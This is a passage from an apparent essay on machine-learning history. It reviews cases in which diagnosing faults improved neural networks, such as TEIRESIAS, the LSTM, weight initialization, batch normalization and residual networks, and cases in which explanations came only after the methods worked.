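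TEIRESIAS had a record of every step, so it could display Rule 184, which had led to the wrong answer. This rule gave weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas* when an organism had a certain shape, stain and use of oxygen and its broader category was unknown. The expert approved the rule but said that MYCIN should have identified the category as Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria. TEIRESIAS displayed the two rules that might have established this and marked the condition that had made each one fail. The expert agreed that neither rule applied to this patient, so a rule had to be missing.

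The expert supplied a rule that if the infection had started in the bloodstream and the culture came from a normally sterile site, there was strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS compared this rule with statistics on the existing ones and reported that similar rules usually included a condition on where the organism had entered the body. The expert agreed to add the condition that it had entered through the gut. When MYCIN ran the case again, it no longer listed *Pseudomonas*, and it listed the two bacteria it had missed, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*. The new rule corrected three errors because the rule that identified those two also needed the organism to be classified as Enterobacteriaceae.

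A fault prompted this investigation, and it was understood before the program was repaired in the same session. The new rule would also apply to later patients. The method also outlasted MYCIN, since *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (1985) cites TEIRESIAS as a precedent for a later system that learned from its failures.

However, the session was a demonstration. Davis had created the fault by deleting an existing rule, and TEIRESIAS addresses the expert in the printed session as "Dr. Davis". The session shows that the method can work, but not how often it did or how much MYCIN's advice improved. Davis also assumed that the machinery for applying the rules was already free of bugs and that an expert could follow it. This was reasonable for MYCIN because people had written every rule in medical terms, but a neural network has no such rules to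 display.

Even MYCIN could explain its reasoning only in terms of its rules. Its developers later found that it couldn't explain why a rule's conclusion followed from its conditions, which was a serious problem when they wanted to use it to teach students. Experts on the project were sometimes astonished by an old rule that seemed to make little sense, so TEIRESIAS prompted anyone who added or changed a rule to write down the reason.

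### Vanishing gradients and the LSTM

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and feeds its activations back into itself, so an early item can affect a much later output. But researchers in the 1980s found it very hard to train such networks to retain anything for long. Hochreiter set out to find the cause in his student thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* (1991). One of his examples was a network that steers a vehicle through a maze and receives an error only when the vehicle reaches a dead end, long after the wrong turn.

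To correct that turn, the training program has to work out how the error depends on activations many steps earlier. It does this by passing an error signal backward through the steps. For a single unit connected to itself with weight w, the signal δ changes at each step like this:

δ(t) = f′(net(t)) · w · δ(t + 1)

Here net(t) is the weighted sum the unit receives at step t, and f′ is the slope of the function that turns this sum into an activation. Going back q steps multiplies the signal by q of these factors.

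The usual function at the time was the logistic sigmoid, f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope is f(x)(1 − f(x)), which is never more than 0.25. With a weight of 1, the signal therefore shrinks to a quarter or less at every step. At most about a millionth of it is left after 10 steps, and at most about 10^−12 after 20. Even if an early input caused the whole error, training makes almost no correction for it.

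*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) explains why the obvious repairs fail. The factor that multiplies the signal at each step stays below 1 for any weight smaller than 4. A larger weight can push the factor above 1, but then the signal explodes. A factor of 1.5, for example, multiplies the signal by more than 3,000 over 20 steps. Larger weights also tend to drive the unit onto the flat ends of the S-curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. Raising the learning rate doesn't help either, because it enlarges the corrections for recent and distant inputs alike.

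The formula also suggests a remedy. The signal keeps its size only if f′(net(t)) · w = 1 at every step. For this to hold for any input, f must be a straight line, and the simplest choice is f(x) = x with w = 1. The factor over 20 steps is then 1^20 = 1. Hochreiter's thesis already had a chapter on "memory nodes" that could carry information for any length of time.

These units had a problem of their own. The same incoming weight had to let in an input worth storing and then keep out everything that followed, so training pushed it in opposite directions. The outgoing weight had a similar conflict between using the stored value and keeping it from disturbing other units. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber solved this with gates, which are units whose activations, between 0 and 1, multiply whatever passes through them. In their long short-term memory (LSTM), the stored value s changes like this:

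s(t) = s(t − 1) + i(t) · g(t)

Here g(t) is the new content and i(t) is the activation of the input gate. When i(t) is near 0, the stored value barely changes. A second gate controls when the rest of the network can read the stored value. The old value s(t − 1) has a weight of exactly 1, so the error signal is multiplied by 1 at each time step while it stays inside the memory cell.

In one test, a network saw a symbol followed by a series of others, then had to produce a final symbol that matched the first. An older training method succeeded in up to 78% of trials when the delay was 4 steps and in none when it was 10. With a delay of 100 steps, the LSTM succeeded in every trial after about 5,000 training sequences on average, while the standard methods failed even after 5 million.

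Another method, Schmidhuber's earlier "chunker", shortened a sequence by storing only the items it had failed to predict, and didn't depend on holding the factor at 1. It solved a third of the trials at a delay of 100. When the researchers made the symbols in between random, so that there was nothing to compress, the chunker failed and the LSTM still succeeded every time. This is fairly good evidence that the diagnosis itself helped, since another idea from the same laboratory didn't do as well. The LSTM's inventors chose the tests themselves, but they chose harder ones than usual because they had found that randomly guessing the weights solved several tasks from earlier papers faster than the methods those papers proposed.

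A fault also prompted this work, and understanding came long before commercial success. In *Deep Learning*, a history of his laboratory, Schmidhuber (2019) writes that the LSTM improved Google's speech recognition in 2015 and was behind Google's and Facebook's translation by 2016–17, after computing had become 1,000 times cheaper. These successes came about 25 years after the thesis, the reverse of the order LeCun described, in which the invention comes before the theory. Schmidhuber is not a neutral historian of his own work, but the thesis supports his account of the dates that matter most here, since it is dated June 15, 1991 and contains both the analysis and the first remedy.

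Hochreiter's analysis also applies to deep networks, where the error signal can vanish because each layer multiplies it much as each time step does in a recurrent network. But he didn't need to know what any trained network had learned. His formula explains why training fails, but we can't use it to find out what a successful LSTM has stored about a sentence it is translating.

### Finding where deep networks stall

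Beginning in 2006, researchers got around the difficulty of training deep networks by using pre-training, in which they trained the layers one at a time without labels before training the whole network on the real task. *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) investigated why ordinary training from random weights, the method that pre-training had replaced, did so badly.

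In this case, performance therefore came about four years before the diagnosis, and people could already avoid the fault by the time it was diagnosed. This somewhat supports Shah's expectation that researchers will keep looking for a cause after the visible problem has gone. It only weakly supports the same claim about companies, because Glorot and Bengio worked at a university and had no product to release.

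Glorot and Bengio (2010) trained networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units each and recorded every layer's activations on the same 300 test images throughout training. In a network with four hidden layers of sigmoid units, the last hidden layer's activations quickly fell to almost 0. The sigmoid is nearly flat there, so hardly any error signal reached the layers below. The network took about 100 rounds of training to begin recovering, and one with five hidden layers never recovered.

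Glorot and Bengio suggested an explanation. At first the lower layers have random weights and pass on nothing useful, so the output layer does better by ignoring them and relying on constants. Training therefore pushes the activations just below the output layer towards 0. This does little harm to units that use the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-curve from −1 to 1, because that curve is steepest at 0. In tanh networks, the layers instead got stuck at the ends of the curve one after another, starting with the first, and Glorot and Bengio couldn't explain why.

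They then worked out how large the random starting weights should be. A unit adds up n_in products of an input and a weight. If the weights are independent and average zero, the variance of the sum is n_in · Var(w) times the variance of the inputs. To keep activations equally spread out from layer to layer, one needs n_in · Var(w) = 1. The error signal travels the other way, and each unit collects it from n_out units in the next layer, so keeping the signal's size steady requires n_out · Var(w) = 1. Both conditions can hold only if the layers are the same size, so Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise:

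Var(w) = 2 / (n_in + n_out)

The common recipe drew each weight evenly from the range between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n was the size of the previous layer. This gives the weights a variance of 1/(3n), so when layers are equal in size, each one cuts the variance of the signal to a third, and five cut it to 1/243. The new formula keeps the signal's variance the same, at least while the units operate on the nearly straight middle part of their activation curve.

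| Test error with five hidden layers | Tanh, old starting weights | Tanh, new starting weights | Softsign, old starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial images of shapes | 27.15% | 15.60% | 16.27% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.76% | 1.64% | 1.64% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 55.9% | 52.92% | 55.78% |
| Reduced ImageNet photographs | 70.58% | 68.57% | 69.14% |

The new starting weights reduced the tanh networks' error on every task, and by a large amount on the shapes. Switching from tanh to softsign, x/(1 + |x|), an S-curve that flattens out more slowly, reduced the error on the shapes almost as much, so trying out different functions could have solved much of that problem without the derivation. On the two sets of photographs, the new starting weights helped tanh networks more than switching to softsign did.

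Measuring each layer separately also kept the researchers from accepting too simple an explanation. With the old weights, the error signal shrank on its way down, as the theory predicted, but the gradients for the weights were about the same size in every layer. The theory could explain this too. A weight's gradient is the activation from below times the error signal from above, and in the lower layers a stronger activation made up for the weaker signal. Soon after training began, however, the signal stopped shrinking. The derivation therefore explains the state of the network at the start better than why the network goes on to learn more. Glorot and Bengio acknowledged that "many of our observations remain unexplained".

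Their formula applies to layers of any size, and it changed how people built later networks. In 2011, Glorot and colleagues reported in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* that networks of rectifier units, which output zero for any negative input, could reach their best performance without pre-training when they had plenty of labeled data. Understanding why the old method failed had helped make pre-training unnecessary for tasks with that much data. As with Hochreiter, though, the diagnosis was about training.

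### Looking inside AlexNet

In 2012 a neural network now known as AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The usual measure is top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct category is not among the program's five top-ranked categories. AlexNet's error was 16.4% with five networks combined, compared with 26.2% for the best entry that didn't use such networks. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) complained that nobody clearly understood why these networks did so well, and that the search for better ones was therefore reduced to trial and error.

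AlexNet is a convolutional network. Its first layer consists of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image and each respond to a particular pattern wherever it occurs. Each filter covers 11 × 11 pixels and moves 4 pixels at a time (the stride). Researchers could already display first-layer filters as small pictures, because their weights correspond directly to pixels. This doesn't work for higher layers, whose inputs are the activations of other filters.

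Zeiler and Fergus found a way to project those higher activations back to the image. They picked one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero and ran the network's operations roughly in reverse. Where the network had kept only the largest activation in a small region, they put the value back in its original position, which they had recorded. They then removed negative values, applied the same filters flipped, and repeated this layer by layer until they reached the pixels. This produced a picture of the pattern that had caused the activation. One group of photographs strongly activated the same feature but seemed to have little in common. The projections showed that the feature was responding to the grass in the background.

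When Zeiler and Fergus visualized the features in AlexNet's design, they saw two faults. The first-layer filters picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. The second layer contained aliasing, in which fine patterns turn into false ones because the image is sampled too coarsely. They blamed this on the first layer's stride of 4 pixels. They shrank the first-layer filters to 7 × 7 pixels and reduced the stride to 2, and the false patterns disappeared from the new pictures.

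| ImageNet error | AlexNet's design | Zeiler and Fergus's design |
|---|---|---|
| One network, top-5, validation images | 18.1% | 16.5% |
| One network, first guess only, validation images | 40.5% | 38.4% |
| Five networks combined, top-5, test images | 16.4% | 15.3% |

The figures for a single AlexNet come from Zeiler and Fergus's own copy, so they built both networks. But the new design differed from AlexNet in more than its first-layer filters and their stride. Its second layer also had a stride of 2, and layers three to five had full connections, whereas AlexNet omitted some so that the network could be split between two graphics processors. Zeiler and Fergus also limited the magnitude of the filters' weights after seeing that a few filters dominated the first layer.

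The pictures prompted the changes to the first two layers, including the limit on dominant filters, but not the extra connections. Since Zeiler and Fergus didn't test the changes separately, the visualization accounts for at most 1.6 percentage points of the reduction in top-5 error for a single network, and its true share is unknown. Halving the stride might have helped even if nobody had noticed aliasing, because it applies each filter at about four times as many positions and so captures more detail. Some of the evidence against AlexNet's design was also available without the new method, since ordinary pictures of the first-layer filters' weights would have shown the gap in those filters.

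With five networks on each side, Zeiler and Fergus's new design beat AlexNet by 1.1 points. AlexNet had beaten its closest rival of another kind by 9.8 points, at a time when nobody could explain it. Zeiler and Fergus gained another half point for a single network by widening three middle layers, a change they didn't attribute to anything in the visualizations.

Of the five cases, this one still supports the debugging view most directly. Potts lists it first among improvements that came from interpretability. Performance came first, but only by about a year. The researchers then examined a network's learned features, found faults in them and built a better network. The method also worked on other layers and other networks, so it was useful for more than the faults they found.

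*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review of the field, objects that the people who invent a method for making pictures of this kind usually also judge by eye what the pictures mean. Zeiler and Fergus had partly answered this objection. When they covered the part of a photograph that a projection had picked out, the feature's activation dropped sharply, so the projection had found what the feature responded to. This doesn't establish that the aliasing had been holding AlexNet back.

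### Checkerboards in generated images

By 2016, neural networks could generate impressive images, but many had a faint checkerboard pattern visible up close. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) traced the pattern to the way the networks enlarged small images. In an operation called deconvolution, each point of the small image adds to a square of points in the larger one. The kernel size is the width of this square, and the stride is how far apart neighboring squares start.

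Suppose the kernel size is 3 and the stride is 2. Along a single row, the first input point contributes to pixels 1 to 3, the second to pixels 3 to 5 and the third to pixels 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 get two contributions, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 get one. The same happens down the columns, and the two patterns multiply, so some pixels in the full image get four contributions and others get one. With a kernel size of 4, every pixel away from the edges gets the same number. In general, the overlap is uneven whenever the kernel size isn't divisible by the stride.

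A network could in principle learn weights that compensate for uneven overlap, but this greatly restricts the filters it can use, and in practice networks don't manage it completely. A kernel size divisible by the stride helps by making the overlap even, but networks with even overlap still often learn weights that produce a similar pattern. Odena and his coauthors therefore enlarged the image in a separate step, copying each pixel into its new neighbors, and then applied an ordinary convolution.

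The evidence that deconvolution caused the artifacts is unusually clear. When the last two layers of a generator used deconvolution, its images had artifacts at two scales. Using deconvolution only in the last layer removed the artifacts at one scale, and using none removed them at both. The artifacts also appeared before training, when all the weights were still random, so nothing the network learned could have been their original cause. Removing deconvolution also worked in networks that repaint a photograph in the style of an artist, which are trained differently.

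The explanation led the researchers to a second problem. Computing the gradient of a convolutional layer involves a deconvolution, so the same unevenness can appear in gradients. This accounted for some of the noise that had long troubled people who try to visualize features. In some image generators, gradients from a second network, which judges the images during training, could also reintroduce the checkerboard pattern. Odena and colleagues acknowledged that they had trouble getting another common way of enlarging images to work, and they did not consider their fix final. They showed its benefits mostly through example images and left more thorough experiments to later papers.

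A visible fault prompted the study about a year after some of the networks it examined had appeared. The study gave builders a replacement they could use immediately, and its explanation applied to much more than the original pattern. However, this study, Olah's best candidate for an improvement due to interpretability, involved almost no interpretability in the strict sense. The researchers could see the fault in an untrained network, and one could work out the uneven overlap by hand. The case fits Byrnes's prediction about architectures, but it isn't evidence that the field would come to understand particular trained models by default.

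### What a list of successes leaves out

Each of these cases is on the list because it succeeded. Potts was arguing for interpretability research when he cited Zeiler and Fergus, and Olah singled out a paper he had coauthored. Shah's warning about unpublished failures also applies here. Five successes could have come from ten attempts or five hundred, and the published accounts would look the same. The cases establish that a diagnosis can lead to a better system, but we can't tell from them how often this happens or how much of the field's progress came from it.

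Most of these cases also lack a comparison with what builders would have done without the diagnosis. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber could test the LSTM against a method based on a different idea, and Glorot and Bengio could compare new starting weights with a new activation function. Nobody knows whether people trying filter sizes at random would have arrived at Zeiler and Fergus's 7 × 7 filters by the next competition or only after years. Zeiler and Fergus noted in their paper that entries in the 2013 competition had already beaten their result.

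The people who made the discoveries also wrote the accounts of them, after they knew the outcome. Research papers normally present a problem, then its cause, then a remedy, even if the researchers stumbled on the remedy first and understood it later. MYCIN's developers had described explanation as an early goal of the project, yet they found it "impossible to recall exactly when the idea was first articulated" and could say only "with hindsight" that it had been part of their model from the start.

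Documents from the time offer some protection against this. The printed TEIRESIAS session is dated December 18, 1975, and Hochreiter stated the question of his thesis years before anyone knew that the LSTM would matter. But even a thesis can be tidier than the work behind it, and attempts that nobody recorded are still missing. A list of methods that worked for years before anyone could explain them could be at least as impressive.

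## Cases in which performance came first and the explanation later

Batch normalization is a leading example. Two Google researchers published it in 2015, and by 2018 most deep networks used it by default. It worked extremely well, but later experiments cast serious doubt on the original paper's explanation. The method had at first looked like another success for the debugging view, because the paper identified a fault, explained its cause and supplied a fix.

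### Batch normalization and its first explanation

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, took the weighted sum x that a unit computes for each example in a training batch and rescaled these sums to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γ · x̂ + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of x in the batch, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If x is 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four images, the mean and the variance are both 5, and the normalized values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network learns γ and β along with its weights, so it can stretch or shift the normalized values if that reduces the loss. After training, fixed averages replace the batch's mean and variance, so the prediction for one image doesn't depend on the others.

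Ioffe and Szegedy added this to a version of Inception, an image classifier, and measured how often its first guess was right:

| Network | Training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Also with 5 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| The same, with 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

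Raising the learning rate fivefold without batch normalization made the weights grow too large for the computer to represent. With batch normalization, training Inception took three days instead of a month, according to *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), a viewer's notes on a talk by Ioffe.

Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the slow training to "internal covariate shift". Each layer takes the activations of the layer below as its inputs, and these change whenever the lower layers' weights change, so the layer has to keep adjusting. They thought normalization helped by keeping the inputs steady. As evidence, they trained a small network to read handwritten digits and showed that the inputs to a typical unit varied less during training with batch normalization. This was compatible with their explanation, but something else could have caused both the steadier inputs and the faster training.

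Other researchers soon treated the explanation as established. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt quoted a later paper that called it "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to optimize. They objected that nobody had defined the key terms clearly enough for the claim to be true or false. By then the idea had also influenced design, as in *Normalization Propagation* (2016), which proposed a method for removing internal covariate shift without relying on batches.

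### Adding the shift back in

The first thorough test of batch normalization came about three years after the method, in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2018). The researchers found it "somewhat shocking" that people understood so little about a method with more than 6,000 citations, and they were not trying to repair anything. They cited Rahimi and Recht's award speech on this point and thanked both men for comments on a draft, so the "alchemy" complaint may have contributed to the study.

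Santurkar and colleagues trained three versions of an image classifier: one without batch normalization, one with it, and one with random noise added after each normalized layer. The noise had a nonzero mean and a distribution that changed at every step, so each layer's inputs kept shifting. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalized one and much better than the one without normalization, even though its inputs were less stable than in either of them. This is evidence against the explanation that batch normalization works by keeping inputs steady. The same amount of noise prevented the network without normalization from training.

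They also tried a broader definition of the shift. For each layer, they compared the gradient before and after updating all the layers below it. If the lower layers' changes were disrupting the layer's learning, these two gradients should have differed more without batch normalization, but they often differed more with it. In a 25-layer linear network without normalization, the two gradients barely differed. With normalization, they were almost uncorrelated, yet the network learned much better.

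Their own explanation was that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. A gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the current weights, so a large step may increase the loss if the slope changes abruptly nearby. With batch normalization, the gradient changed far less along each step, nearly 100 times less early in training, so training could safely use larger steps. They also proved, under certain assumptions, that adding a normalized layer makes the loss smoother.

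The noise experiment is strong evidence against the original explanation because the researchers manipulated the supposed cause directly. Their evidence for smoothness is weaker because they didn't vary smoothness on its own. Apart from the proof, they showed only that two things occurred together, as Ioffe and Szegedy had. Other ways of rescaling activations also made the loss smoother and training faster, as expected if smoothness matters, but those methods may have shared another effect that sped up training.

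Later papers also challenged the smoothness account. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, argued that being able to take larger steps helps only when larger steps improve training. With small batches, the best learning rate was about the same with and without normalization and was well below the highest stable one, yet the normalized networks were still more accurate. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) found no evidence that batch normalization makes the loss smoother along the path that training takes, at least when each step uses the whole dataset. Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, published a counterexample to another claim by Santurkar and colleagues, that normalization starts a network closer to a good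 solution.

There are other explanations. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes at least part of the benefit to the way normalization separates the length of a unit's weight vector from its direction. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes at least part of it to a limit on how sharply the network's output can change with its input. Different explanations may be true of different networks. For example, Santurkar and colleagues deliberately left out residual networks, which De and Smith studied. When ICML gave the original paper its test of time award in 2025, the talk was titled *Batch Normalization: the right, the wrong, and the unexpected*. A good test of the first explanation came about three years after the original paper, and after more than eleven years there is still no explanation that everyone accepts.

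### Residual networks

Residual networks are a mixed case, because their inventors understood part of the problem before they fixed it. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared ordinary networks of 20 and 56 layers on small photographs. The deeper network did worse even on its training images, so overfitting was not the cause.

The researchers reasoned that a 56-layer network can always match a 20-layer one. It could copy those 20 layers and let the other 36 pass their input along unchanged. A good solution therefore existed, but training failed to find it. Their remedy was to add each block's input x to its output through a shortcut:

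y = F(x) + x

Here F is whatever the layers in the block compute. To pass the input along unchanged, they now only have to output zero.

Going from 18 to 34 layers raised an ordinary network's top-1 error on ImageNet from 27.94% to 28.54%. In residual networks, which add shortcut connections, the same change lowered the error from 27.88% to 25.03%. An ensemble of residual networks with up to 152 layers then won the 2015 ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 3.57%.

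But He and colleagues didn't know why the ordinary networks were so hard to train. They thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause, because the networks used batch normalization and the gradients were of a healthy size. They left the reason to future study. Several explanations followed:

- **March 2016, after three months.** He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, showed that the shortcuts let part of the error signal reach any earlier block without passing through any weights. This works only if the shortcut multiplies the signal by exactly 1, as in the LSTM's memory cell. Halving it at each of 54 blocks leaves about 6 × 10^−17 of the direct signal, and networks built this way either failed or had an error of at least 12.35%, compared with 6.61%.
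- **May 2016, after five months.** Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, pointed out that a signal can go through each block or around it, which gives 2^54 routes through 54 blocks. Most of the gradient in a 110-layer network came through routes only 10 to 34 layers deep. Deleting most single blocks from a trained network made no noticeable difference, while deleting any layer from an ordinary 15-layer network reduced it to guessing.
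- **February 2017, after 14 months.** Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, found that gradients in deep ordinary networks keep their size but become almost unrelated from one input to another. Their correlation halves with each layer. In residual networks with batch normalization, it falls only in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers.
- **February 2020, after four years.** De and Smith explained why shortcuts and batch normalization work so well together. In an untrained network without normalization, each block's layers contribute as much variance as the shortcut. With normalization, those in block ℓ contribute only about 1/(ℓ + 1) of the total. Most blocks in a deep network therefore start out passing their input along almost unchanged.

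These explanations don't entirely agree. Veit and colleagues thought short routes helped by avoiding vanishing gradients. The original team had considered vanishing gradients an unlikely cause of the training difficulty, and Balduzzi and colleagues distinguished them from shattered gradients. Researchers were still studying the question in 2025 (*On residual network depth*).

All four explanations nevertheless led to new designs. Kaiming He and colleagues moved the other operations off the shortcut, which reduced a 164-layer network's error from 5.93% to 5.46%, and trained a 1,001-layer network. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) applied the idea of many short routes in a 14-layer network with ten parallel branches in each block. Its error was 6.42%, about the same as that of a 110-layer residual network with as many weights. Balduzzi and colleagues designed starting weights that prevented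 shattering, and in preliminary experiments trained networks of about 200 layers without shortcuts.

De and Smith ran the simplest test. To check whether normalization helps by shrinking what each block adds, they removed it and multiplied each block's contribution by a number that started at 0 and that the network could adjust. A 1,000-layer network trained this way reached 94.3% accuracy on small photographs, compared with 94.6% with batch normalization. When the multiplier started at 1, even a 100-layer network failed to train. This is better evidence than a measurement of smoothness, because De and Smith reproduced the benefit by supplying only the proposed cause.

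The explanation of batch normalization was also useful. In *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, Brock, De and colleagues (2021) wrote that they had to understand the method's benefits before they could do without it. They listed four from earlier research and looked for another way to get each. One of their networks matched a leading classifier on ImageNet and trained up to 8.7 times faster, and their largest set a record accuracy of 86.5%. The networks also needed a new way to limit large gradients and a good deal of redesign, so the explanations weren't enough by themselves, but they did change the next model, six years after batch normalization was introduced.

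Explaining batch normalization didn't make normalization obsolete. Language models had already moved to layer normalization, which uses the activations for a single example, partly because batch normalization makes each example's result depend on the others in its batch. Builders could see that problem without knowing why batch normalization worked. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) noted that most modern networks still had normalization layers. That paper also shows how quickly an explanation can follow a working method. It analyzed a replacement for normalization layers that *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) had proposed the same month, after its inventors noticed that the layers behave much like a scaled tanh curve.

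### Word2vec and the matrix behind it

The explanation of word2vec came sooner and is closer to interpretability in the strict sense. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google introduced word2vec in 2013. It gives each word a vector, a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes it as an empirical method that relied on many tricks.

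One variant goes through a large body of text and pairs each word w with the words c that occur near it. For every real pair, it also makes k false pairs by combining w with words drawn at random. Training adjusts the vectors so that the product w · c is high for real pairs and low for false ones. In 2014, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg worked out what the product converges to if the vectors are long enough. *Word Embeddings as Statistical Estimators* (2023) and several other papers restate their result:

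w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) · P(c)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Suppose a text contains a million pairs, of which 1,000 have "coffee" as the word and 2,000 have "cup" as the neighbor. By chance, the two would occur together twice. If they actually occur together 100 times, their PMI is log 50, or about 3.9. With five false pairs for each real one (k = 5), "coffee" and "cup" appear in training 100 times as a real pair and about 10 times as a false one. The product of their vectors then settles at log(100/10), or about 2.3, which equals the PMI minus log k (log 50 − log 5).

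Writing down this number for every pair of words gives a huge table, or matrix. Word2vec approximately factorizes this matrix, which means it finds two smaller sets of vectors whose products approximate the entries, without ever constructing the matrix itself. This explains why "coffee" and "tea" have similar vectors. They are associated with many of the same words, so their rows in the matrix are similar. The explanation also showed that the new neural method was closely related to older methods that counted words.

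The formula doesn't explain everything. *Comprehend DeepWalk as Matrix Factorization* (2015) points out that the formula assumes vectors with enough dimensions to set the product for each pair independently. Shorter vectors can't fit every pair exactly, and *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) explains that training gives more weight to pairs that occur often. Most pairs of words never occur together, which makes their PMI minus infinity. Factorizing the table directly also gave somewhat worse results than word2vec on grammatical analogies, such as "walk" is to "walked" as "jump" is to "jumped", so the way word2vec approximates the table seems to matter. The formula also doesn't assign a meaning to any single number in a word's vector.

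Levy and Goldberg seem to have done this work out of curiosity, since word2vec was successful and had no obvious fault. Their explanation came about a year after the method. The result was also useful beyond word2vec. According to *Why So Down?* (2019), a later method called Swivel factorized the PMI table directly and dealt with the infinite entries. *Collaborative Item Embedding Model for Implicit Feedback Data* (2018) used the same type of table to recommend products. It is harder to say how much the proof improved these methods, because researchers were already moving in that direction. GloVe, another method that factorizes a table of word counts, came out the same year as the proof.

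### DARPA's explainable AI program

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded research on explanation on a much larger scale. It announced its explainable AI program in 2016, and research began in 2017, about five years after AlexNet's victory. DARPA was concerned that machine learning had become very capable but couldn't provide explanations of its decisions to the people who would have to use it, such as intelligence analysts and the operators of autonomous vehicles. No particular fault prompted the program. DARPA wanted these users to understand the systems, trust them only as much as was warranted and manage them effectively.

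The program funded eleven teams to build explainable systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. Some teams trained neural networks to learn features that people could name, some used models whose structure was easier to read, and others fitted a simpler model to the behavior of an opaque one. The teams then tested the explanations on users.

In their 2021 retrospective, David Gunning and colleagues concluded that there was no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough, and could hinder them if they took too much effort to interpret. Explanations were most helpful when the AI was wrong. Gunning and colleagues also suggested that training a system to give explanations might sometimes make it more accurate, by giving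 it more to learn from.

The program is good evidence for Lipton's impression that demand for interpretability comes from people outside the core field. It also fits the deliberate-effort view, since these teams did the work because somebody paid for it. It is weak evidence about later models, because its main lessons concerned what users preferred, trusted and could do, and a method can succeed on all three without changing how anyone designs the next network.

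### Did the builders already know?

If Rahimi was right that builders know things they don't publish, the inventors of batch normalization and residual networks may have understood from the start why their methods worked.

Parts of the later explanations were already in the original papers. Ioffe and Szegedy observed in 2015 that multiplying a layer's weights by a constant doesn't change its normalized output, and that larger weights get smaller gradients, which limits their growth. The later account based on the length and direction of weights starts from much the same property. Ioffe and Szegedy had also learned from a fault. In their first experiments, they computed the normalization separately from the gradient step, and the model blew up. They showed that a gradient step can increase an added constant that the normalization then subtracts, so the constant keeps growing while the loss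 stays the same. This is why they made normalization part of the network. Similarly, the residual network team expected each block to make only small changes to its input, and measurements supported this four years before De and Smith explained its importance.

However, the batch normalization team put its main intuition in the paper's title, and that was the part of the paper that did worst in later tests. The residual network team said it didn't know why deep ordinary networks failed. Three months later, its own analysis produced a better block. If the team had already understood this in 2015, it would have had good reason to use that block in that year's competition.

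In *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering*, a response to Rahimi's speech, the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár wrote that a new deep learning idea fails until it suddenly starts to work, and "very often it's unclear what specifically made it work". He had twice found theoretical problems with a popular method and was told in response that it worked well in practice. Huszár accepted using methods before there was a theory, as LeCun recommended, but thought it was a problem if a method worked for different reasons than its inventors gave.

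Builders' intuitions therefore probably shorten the lag between performance and explanation somewhat, but they don't remove it. Ioffe and Szegedy had several ideas about why batch normalization worked, some much better than others, and they couldn't tell from the method's success which were right. Inception would have trained just as quickly whichever explanation they believed, so they had little practical reason to run the noise experiment.

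## What faults in large models taught their builders

A team whose network won't train can't put off the explanation as easily as Ioffe and Szegedy could. One argument is that scale forces builders to understand their failures, which cost more as models grow. Builders of a small network can try a dozen changes and keep whatever helps. But when a run occupies thousands of processors for weeks, a blind second attempt may waste as much money as the first, so the team has a strong reason to find out what went wrong.

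But the cost also makes the cause harder to find. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* that few people could investigate such failures because reproducing them took so many resources. A team can also get past a failure without finding its cause by restarting from a saved copy of the model and skipping some data, as Google did in 2022 with its language model PaLM.

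### Attention scores that grow too large

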